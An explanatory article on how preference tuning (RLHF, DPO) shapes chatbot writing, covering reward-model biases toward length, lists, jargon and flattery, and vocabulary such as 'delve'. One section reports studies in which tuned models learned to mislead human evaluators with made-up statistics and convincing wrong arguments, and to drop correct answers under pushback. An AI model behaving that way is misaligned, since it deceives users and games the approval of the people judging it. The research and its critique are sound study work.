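# How reinforcement learning from human feedback can distort human writing and communication

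## How human ratings train a language model, and how they can reach a user's text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT when it announced the chatbot in 2022, and other leading developers have since used it or similar methods. People now write emails, essays and reports with the resulting assistants. The assistants often change users' text, and how much of the change results from the ratings is an open question.

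In 2021 a university student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not yet outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave the student's draft to Claude Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and asked for a grammar edit. The model removed "perhaps" and added the condition that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently and reap their advantages. It also reversed the student's reason, saying that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which does not support the conclusion that the country should wait.

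Abdulhai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a possible explanation for such changes. Training a model to get positive reactions from people in general, with no way to track what a particular writer wants, may favour text that most readers find convincing, a sort of written clickbait.

### From next-word prediction to an assistant

Training starts with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in existing text. Such a model continues the text it is given but does not reliably answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to Florida's governor, an act on internet gambling and a note on the Gregorian calendar.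 Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, answers in two sentences and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes much of that difference. Developers collect example requests with good answers and continue the next-token training on the answers, so that the model learns to imitate them. In the recipe that OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, this took roughly 10,000 examples, most of them by human writers. After SFT, a model can already improve a paragraph on request, but it has not had any signal about which of two acceptable improvements people like more.

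That signal comes from paired comparisons. A rater reads a request and two answers, usually from the model in training or a closely related one, and marks which is better. Some interfaces offer a scale of five or eight steps, from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training on it. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the winning answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Most of these raters work for specialised vendors and follow long written instructions, though some companies also collect choices from ordinary users by showing them two answers side by side. The data reflects any tastes the raters share, including a known preference for long answers and for agreement.

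### The reward model and the penalty

A reward model turns the comparisons into a score. Developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned model and replace its word-predicting output with a single number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a request $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests between pairs, links these scores to the raters' choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

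Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two answers' scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to every answer's score would not change any probability.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

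$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, normally the one that came out of SFT. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without it the model could drift into text unlike anything the raters judged, where the reward model's scores mean little, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

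The goal has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Tuning reweights what the starting model could already write. Because the reward is divided by $\beta$, which is often small, and then exponentiated, modest differences in reward can cause large differences in behaviour.

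In a hypothetical example, a model asked to improve a paragraph uses polished phrasing 30% of the time before tuning, and plain phrasing with the same content 70% of the time. Raters who compare the two choose the polished version 60% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. If $\beta=0.1$, tuning multiplies the odds of polished over plain phrasing by $\exp(0.405/0.1)=1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The odds rise from 3:7 to about 25:1, so the polished share rises from 30% to about 96%. If $\beta=1$, the odds multiply by only 1.5, and the polished share rises to about 39%.

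Raters chose the plain version 40% of the time, yet at $\beta=0.1$ the model writes it only about 4% of the time. Training favors a high average score and does not try to reproduce the raters' split. A $\beta$ of about 0.32 would produce 60% polished text, but only by coincidence. If raters had preferred polish only 55% of the time, the polished share at $\beta=0.1$ would still reach 76%. The last 4% of plain phrasing remains because removing it would increase the penalty for moving away from the starting model slightly more than it would increase the reward.

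Real training is messier than this calculation. Two answers differ in dozens of ways at once, so raters hardly ever compare polish alone, and the reward model must be fitted to a finite sample of their choices. The optimisation only approximates the exact solution. Developers also repeat the process, and Meta documented five rounds for Llama 2. If they measure each round's penalty from the model that the previous round produced, a high $\beta$ limits the total change less than it seems to. Three such rounds at $\beta=1$, with the same reward gap, would raise the polished share from 30% to 59%. The 96% is therefore not a forecast for any actual chatbot. The mechanism still applies, however, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works it out for one feature, agreement with a belief the user has stated. To a first approximation, tuning makes agreement more common when the starting model's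 agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than its other answers, and a bias in the raters' choices can create that gap. The same algebra holds for polish, hedging or any other feature of a text.

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, begins from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a request, so it drops out when the Bradley-Terry formula takes their difference. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from each pair, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one:

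$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and the change is larger when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. In theory DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so under the same assumptions the polished share would again be 96%. The term "preference tuning" covers both RLHF and DPO.

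### From a rating to a user's paragraph

For human ratings to have removed the "perhaps" from the student's sentence, four things would have to be true. First, raters would have to favour unhedged prose when the answers are otherwise about equal. Second, the reward model would have to learn that preference, rather than a preference for something correlated with it, such as a more direct answer to the question. Third, tuning would have to make hedges rarer than they were in the same model just before tuning. Fourth, the student would have to keep the edit.

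Evidence for one of these does little to support the others. Raters may dislike hedges, but the reward model may have too few examples to learn that preference. A tuned model may delete every "perhaps", but users may put each one back. In the student's case, nobody accepted the edit, because researchers requested it years after the student had finished. Abdulhai and colleagues have separate evidence about the writer's role, from an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay with or without access to a model. Participants who had the model generate much of their text found the result less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, but were about as satisfied with it. So writers can accept a change even when they notice it.

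"Distortion" can also mean several things, since an assisted text can depart from what the writer meant, from what the writer would have written alone, or from what the writer would have conveyed to readers. We can check for the first by comparing the text with the writer's draft or stated opinion, and the reversed reason in the edited paragraph looks like a clear case. The second requires a comparison with unassisted work. The student's essay allows one because it belongs to a collection in which 86 students drafted an essay, received comments from an expert and revised it themselves, all before ChatGPT existed, so we can compare a model's revision with a human revision of the same draft. We can check for the third only by asking readers what they take from each version about the argument or its author.

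These comparisons can give different results. An assistant may give someone writing in a second language a sentence that she could not have written alone but that says exactly what she meant. An assistant's revision of an apology can keep every claim the author made and still seem cold to the recipient. A lot of disagreement about whether AI "distorts" writing is about which comparison to make.

### Separating RLHF from the rest of the training

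Comparing a base model with the released chat model built on it doesn't isolate what RLHF does to prose, because the two differ by all the training in between, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone can account for much of the difference. Studies of side effects in creative writing have typically made this comparison, according to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which instead follows one model's fiction through the separate stages of its training.

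The Allen Institute publishes intermediate versions of its OLMo models, so outsiders can examine how the models change during training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of likely ways to continue at each step, of OLMo-2 models writing stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced it by 42.3% and direct preference optimization (DPO) by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. Someone comparing only the models before and after all this training would have attributed the whole drop to "alignment" in both cases and missed that the main cause differed.

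Sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user against the facts, is a clearer example of the problem because so many people treat it as the textbook product of human ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base to release, on multiple-choice questions. They found two different behaviours that are both called sycophancy. The first was leaning towards a claim about the answer that appeared in the prompt. Every base model already did this, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. This came from ordinary text prediction. The second was dropping a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". This was largely absent from base models and present in all the tuned ones, but the training stages that increased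 it differed between model families. In the Tülu 3 models it was strongest straight after SFT, and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. The questions had single-letter answers and the main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the result does not transfer directly to essays. It is still a good reason not to conclude that raters wanted a behaviour just because a chat model shows it and its base model doesn't.

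The prompts differ as well. A base model needs examples in its prompt before it will answer a question, and the formatting of those examples can carry over into its answers. For this reason, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tested base models with two sets of examples, one with lists and bold type and one without. A chat product often adds a system prompt to the user's request, which contains standing instructions from the developer that the user does not see. An instruction there to be friendly or concise changes the prose without any training.

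Human feedback is only one part of current post-training (everything after the base model), which Lambert describes as a mixture of methods. The Tülu 3 recipe used about a million mostly machine-written examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and a short run of reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly with checkable rewards and added preference-based reward models near the end. Several recipes from 2026 train a group of specialist models, about ten in some cases, and then distil them into one. Language models also do much of the judging now, sometimes against written principles or a checklist for the particular request. One such checklist in Lambert's book, for a museum exhibit, includes engaging language and a well-organised answer, so a model's judgement can reintroduce preferences about style without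 a human rater. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and machine preference data is the reverse, so a machine judge's quirks are likely to be consistent. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and machine preference data in the latest commercial models.

Olmo 3, whose recipe is public, shows how much post-training can differ from what the term RLHF suggests. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the SFT data for the chat version includes text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, that a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs, and that the final reinforcement learning stage uses checkable rewards and no KL penalty. Human ratings may still have shaped Olmo 3 indirectly, through the older models it imitates. A change that appears at SFT could therefore still come from an older model's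 RLHF, and a change that appears at DPO may come from a model's judgments rather than people's.

Comparing a model just before and just after preference tuning shows the effect of that tuning much better than comparing end points. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert asks the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 what RLHF is, once after SFT only and again after DPO. The SFT version answers in four paragraphs of continuous prose. The DPO version covers similar ground in a longer answer with a numbered list, bold labels and separate blocks for applications and challenges, even though the developers used a variant of DPO that corrects for length. This is only one prompt, chosen as an illustration, but both versions share the same base model and SFT, so the extra structure must come from the preference stage or from chance.

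A difference between published checkpoints does not necessarily come from human taste. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) calls such comparisons observational, because successive training stages change the data along with the objective. A proper experiment would start two runs from the same SFT model, with the same requests, pairs of answers and $\beta$, and change only who judged the pairs. Outside researchers lack some of the material to do this. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

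## What raters and reward models favour in prose

Developers use a reward model as a stand-in for human raters, but its scores can differ from people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human and reward-model preferences on the same pairs of answers. On average, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. Some of the habits that people blame on raters' taste may therefore come from the reward model instead.

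### Pairs that differ in one feature

Long answers tend to contain more information and more lists, so we can't tell from raters' everyday choices whether they liked the length, the information or the lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery or vagueness. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The study compares the two rewrites, so both carry any traces of rewriting. In one example of jargon, a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and body weight is rewritten to mention "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

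The study used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. The flattery questions contained an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions asked about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. The vagueness questions needed expertise, so their three judges were study authors, which makes that result weaker evidence about the public's taste.

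The four reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and chose the vague answer in about 61%. On both jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The models chose the version structured as a list in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. People chose flattering answers about half the time, and the models chose them slightly less often.

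Chatbots acting as judges did worse on flattery. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Language models now make many of the judgements used in training, so they could be the source of some of the flattery in newer assistants.

The human votes in this comparison are noisy. Agreement among the three judges was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery, counting a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Random voting would average 75%. Much of the pair-by-pair disagreement on those two features may therefore reflect chance in the human votes. The overall shares are more reliable. The longer answer won only 33.7% of the 89 pairs left after Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped ties, and random voting would rarely produce a share that low.

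They also correlated the difference in each feature with the choice. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the opposite signs matter more than the ratio, because they show that on average people slightly disfavoured these features while the model clearly favoured them.

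### Where the reward models' preferences come from

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 of these pairs, when only one of the two answers had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn slight imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

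Reward models seem to me to confuse jargon with expertise rather than exaggerate a preference in their training data. They chose jargon no more often than it was chosen in that data. Technical terms in ordinary answers often come with real expertise, so a reward model that has only seen the two together may score the terms highly on their own. People mostly rejected jargon when it was added to an otherwise similar answer.

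The paper calls the winning answers in this data "human-chosen", but people chose only a small part of them. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists who labelled each portion of the original 81,973 pairs (the four reward models used a later version). Human annotators labelled about 17%, GPT-4 about 10%, and an older reward model called ArmoRM the remaining 73%. Nearly half of the human portion is safety data, in which a refusal wins if the request is harmful and loses if it isn't. That leaves 7,221 pairs, or about 9% of the total, in which people rated the helpfulness of ordinary answers.

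The subject matter also differs greatly from what most people write. Half of the pairs that ArmoRM scored are mathematics problems and another 14% concern code. Only 337 are editing requests and 794 are creative writing. A reward model trained mostly on mathematics and code has little chance to learn that numbered steps suit a proof better than a condolence letter.

So a language model tuned against these reward models could drift towards longer and vaguer prose even though the people in the study preferred the opposite. Better raters would not necessarily fix this. We can't tell from this finding what happened to the student's "perhaps", because hedging was not among the five features studied. Particular words and familiar phrasing were not among them either, and raters may have their own tastes for those. We also don't know whether the private reward models behind commercial assistants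 have the same flaws.

### Retraining with counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with a technique called counterfactual data augmentation. To reduce the reward for jargon, they took training pairs in which neither answer had any, asked GPT-4o to add some to the losing answer, and kept the other answer as the winner. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them.

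Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement in agreement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. Disagreement also fell by 3.4 points for length, but that could easily be chance. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, though those changes could be chance too.

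The rises are to be expected, because every new pair puts the feature on the losing side. This helps if the reward model overrates the feature and hurts if the model's preference matches people's, so someone has to decide in advance which preferences are mistakes. The correction barely changed scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But the study did not tune a language model with the corrected reward models, so the correction's effect on prose is unknown.

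### Lists, bold type and length

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined about 50,000 votes cast outside the laboratory, on Chatbot Arena, and found that users tended to prefer longer answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. Winning answers averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for losing ones. When GPT-4 judged answers in other data, it usually showed the same preferences more strongly, and it also favoured emojis and links, which the human voters did not.

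Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of formatting by removing one feature at a time from answers and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs and the version with emojis in 86.75%. ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled most of the Skywork data, preferred bold type in 98% of pairs but showed no preference for or against lists. A newer reward model trained on that data could therefore learn to favour bold type even if human raters did not. People did not judge these pairs, so we can't tell how much of the models' preference is excessive.

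In the same study, Zhang and colleagues traced a bias from the training data to a model's output. They first removed every training pair containing bold type or lists, and the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured lists, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. A similar amount of data favouring bold type raised the preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%. They then used four reward models, three with injected biases and one without, to tune Llama 3 8B by DPO. All four tuned models used more bold type and lists than the starting model, including the one whose reward model had no injected bias. Their explanation is that a model can add formatting more easily than it can improve an answer.

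This tests the question more directly than a comparison of published models does, because the starting model stayed the same while the reward model changed. But the injected preferences were artificial, and nobody asked users whether they wanted the extra lists.

In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had achieved over supervised fine-tuning in their experiments, so part of what developers had measured as helpfulness was length. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) summarises one of the cases from Singhal's study, in which a model tuned on a reward model of StackExchange upvotes wrote lengthy answers of lower quality.

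Researchers have since tried to remove length and format from the measurement. AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an automatic judge, gained a length-controlled version, and Chatbot Arena introduced style-controlled rankings in 2024. Style control extends the Bradley-Terry formula with a term for the difference in style:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma\cdot(s_A-s_B)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's strength, $s$ describes features of its answer such as length and the number of lists, and $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of those features on voters. Ranking the models by $\theta$ alone estimates how they would compare if their answers had the same style. This reduces the incentive to use formatting to improve a model's rank, but it doesn't change the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes will still reward lists.

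Another approach is to have the judge score specific qualities before a winner is computed. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in UltraFeedback, a data set in which GPT-4 scored each answer for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and compliance with the instructions. Repairing a finished reward model has less predictable results. One model, retrained against several known biases, chose bold type less often than the original (77.5% against 95.5%) but lists more often (84% against 68.5%).

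A preference for longer answers isn't always an error. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave in late 2023. Among answers to the same request, length, formatting and refusal wording were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures designed to capture the qualities people had said they valued, such as factual accuracy. People who asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, so they had some insight into their own taste. A single reward model trained on everyone's ratings would average their preferences with those of people who wanted longer answers.

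What raters favour also depends on who they are and what they were asking about. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three collections of human feedback and found that general votes from arena-style comparisons did not appear to favour politeness, while the other two collections did.

### More convincing, or better?

Training for approval may also produce text that persuades people without being right, which is more worrying than jargon or bold type because it is harder to see. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers, so that they could measure approval and correctness separately.

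In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage available. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Each comparison covered 250 questions, before and after RLHF, and the evaluators didn't know which model had produced the output.

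Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for reading, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general Chatbot Arena votes. For programming they had too few human judgements to train one, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how their students checked code. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but approval rose and the evaluators made more mistakes:

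| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counted only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, so they were not simply trying less hard after RLHF. In the reading task, the earlier model's arguments for wrong answers were sometimes self-contradictory, while the tuned model's were more consistent and supported by better-sounding fabrications. One evaluator accepted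 a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the original paper's code and found serious problems. In the reading task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded. The model being trained was given a passage cut to a fraction of its length, and GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Training could hardly teach the model to answer correctly under those conditions, and in the reruns it learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

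Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. Next, they cut the passage short again and hid it from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the full passage explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the new prompts may have removed the original effect. They tested only the version with Chatbot Arena rewards and did not repeat the human study. They also found shortened inputs in roughly a third of the programming problems, but did not establish how much this changed the result.

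In a reply printed with the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues said they left out the passage deliberately, to imitate raters who have no time to check long sources, and that shortened inputs are common in practice. The first point is partly fair, because real raters often can't check everything. But the original paper presented its pipeline as standard and mentioned neither restriction. Its figures show what can happen when the source of the reward can't check the answer, and should not be read as estimates of what RLHF usually does.

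Some separate evidence suggests that approval and empty language can rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by around 9.8% and empty rhetoric by around 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) rose by about 4% each. Weasel words make a text less committal, so training for approval doesn't always produce the bolder prose that the edit to the student's essay might suggest.

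Ordinary editing has a problem much like the flaw in Wen and colleagues' reading task. A reward model that scores a revised paragraph may be given the draft, but it has no access to what the writer meant and often can't check the facts. It can score the revision on how well it reads and whether it resembles the draft. If the writer only half-expressed her reason, a fluent version of the wrong reason may score as highly as the right one. Nobody has yet run Wen and colleagues' experiment on editing, with the writer supplying the correct answer.

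## Why chatbots overuse certain words and constructions

The word "delves" appeared about 0.2 times per million words in 2020 in abstracts on PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. By early 2024 it appeared about 14 times per million. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words like this, including "intricate" and "underscores". Each had become much more common without any discovery or event to explain the increase, and when Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT write abstracts, it used each word more than human authors did. Scientists' use of chatbots probably explains the spread into abstracts, but it doesn't explain why chatbots favour these words.

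### Early explanations of "delve"

The text a chatbot learned from is unlikely to explain why it overuses certain words. Juzek and Ward found these words far less often in scientific preprints, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts. But they couldn't check OpenAI's actual training data, so they couldn't rule this explanation out.

Another theory is that models picked up these words from their raters' English. Developers often hire raters in the Global South, and some commentators suggested that words like "delve" are more common in Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in the International Corpus of English, but the test was weak. The corpus has only about a million words for most varieties, and "delve" was rarer than one in a million even in PubMed abstracts. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) gives a better reason for doubt, since it found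 that models overuse words for care, emphasis and importance in several languages. A dialect of English wouldn't obviously cause that, though habits learned in English could carry over.

Juzek and Ward also found no evidence that the model's architecture or algorithms were responsible. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 share most of these, yet ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly easier to predict than human ones only for the chat version. This suggested that something in the tuning was responsible, so they recruited 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the 21 words. The 607 relevant ratings they kept showed no significant preference overall. Abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence did worse than the rest, perhaps because people had already come to associate the word with chatbots. The materials were also poor, because ChatGPT had to include words such as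 "surpasses" whether or not they fit the study.

### Comparing a model before and after tuning

Juzek and Ward (2025) tried again with a better design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They took 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and gave the first half of each to the base and tuned (Instruct) versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. Each version continued the abstracts, producing more than two million words in total, and Juzek and Ward compared how often each word appeared.

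| Word | Base (per million words) | Instruct (per million words) |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The list contains some noise. "Radar" rose because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model kept mentioning it. The paper's 8,343% increase for "nuanced" is very unstable, because a rate of 0.6 per million means the word appeared roughly once in everything the base model wrote. The general pattern is more reliable. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors had in the real second halves. The increases also included 28 of 32 words that earlier research had linked to chatbots.

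This comparison, like others between a base model and its released version, can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Juzek and Ward argue that human feedback is the most plausible cause of the overuse because none of the other differences between the models is known to produce it. That is a reason to test the raters, which they did next.

### Imitating the raters

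For each of 50 papers, the researchers had the Instruct model write 500 short abstracts from the paper's keywords. To keep people from reacting to "delve" itself, they threw out any abstract that contained one of the 21 words from the earlier study. They scored each remaining abstract by adding up the percentage increase of every word in it from Base to Instruct and dividing the total by 1,000. For 30 of the papers, they paired a high-scoring abstract with a low-scoring one of about the same length. The average scores were 7.2 and 1.7, respectively.

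Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people online, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workforce that developers hire. They asked each person to choose one abstract from each of 20 pairs. They excluded 187 people, most of them for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 judgements. People chose the abstract with more of the tuned model's words 52.4% of the time.

The paper calls this preference highly significant, but its main test treats all 4,039 judgements as independent, although the same people and the same 30 pairs recur throughout. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its reported significance comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%, the relevant comparison. The published figures imply a 95% interval of about 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes an even split, so the experiment suggests a preference but doesn't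 establish one.

The results for "nuanced" also fit the theory poorly. Its frequency rose more than any other word's, and a single use adds 8.3 to an abstract's score, more than the average high-scoring abstract's total. Yet when the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that the word stood out, as "delve" had. If so, Meta's raters might have liked it before it got a bad reputation, but nobody has evidence of that.

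Both abstracts in every pair came from a model that Meta had already tuned, and they could differ in ways besides vocabulary. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this and say they could not reproduce the conditions of paid raters. They suggest that raters who have no time to judge the content may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Raters' age may matter too, since they tend to be young and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT.

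### From words to grammar

Tuned models also build sentences differently. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, blogs, fiction and television scripts. They asked each model to write 500 more words in the same style, then compared the result with the human author's own continuation. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 at two sizes. Removing refusals and unusable answers left 8,290 texts with output from all six. In these, the researchers counted 66 features of vocabulary and grammar from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

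GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate, and the passive without a named agent about half as often as people did. The result is dense, noun-heavy prose, even when its prompt includes a sample of informal speech.

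The Llama base models stayed much closer to human writing than the Instruct versions did, and larger models were no closer than smaller ones. Vocabulary differed in the same way. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "tapestry" at more than 150 times the human rate, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. The smaller Llama base model's most overused word was "Deborah", largely because one text repeated it 308 times.

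Base models learn to continue text, so continuation tasks probably suit them better than they suit chatbots. But the gap is large in other comparisons too. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base and tuned models continue the same human openings at similar lengths. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'.

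Base models also differ from human writing in style. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) examined 13 models, including some base models, and found that each differed from human text by more than 10% on at least 15 of 24 style features. But a 10% difference is much smaller than a fivefold one, so a base model can differ from human text on many features and still resemble it more than a tuned model does.

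Reinhart and colleagues attribute the gap to "instruction tuning", their term for all the training between the base model and the released model. They say either raters' preferences or the choice of training tasks could explain differences between the tuned models, but they can't determine the cause because developers don't publish the details.

### Em dashes as a test of rival explanations

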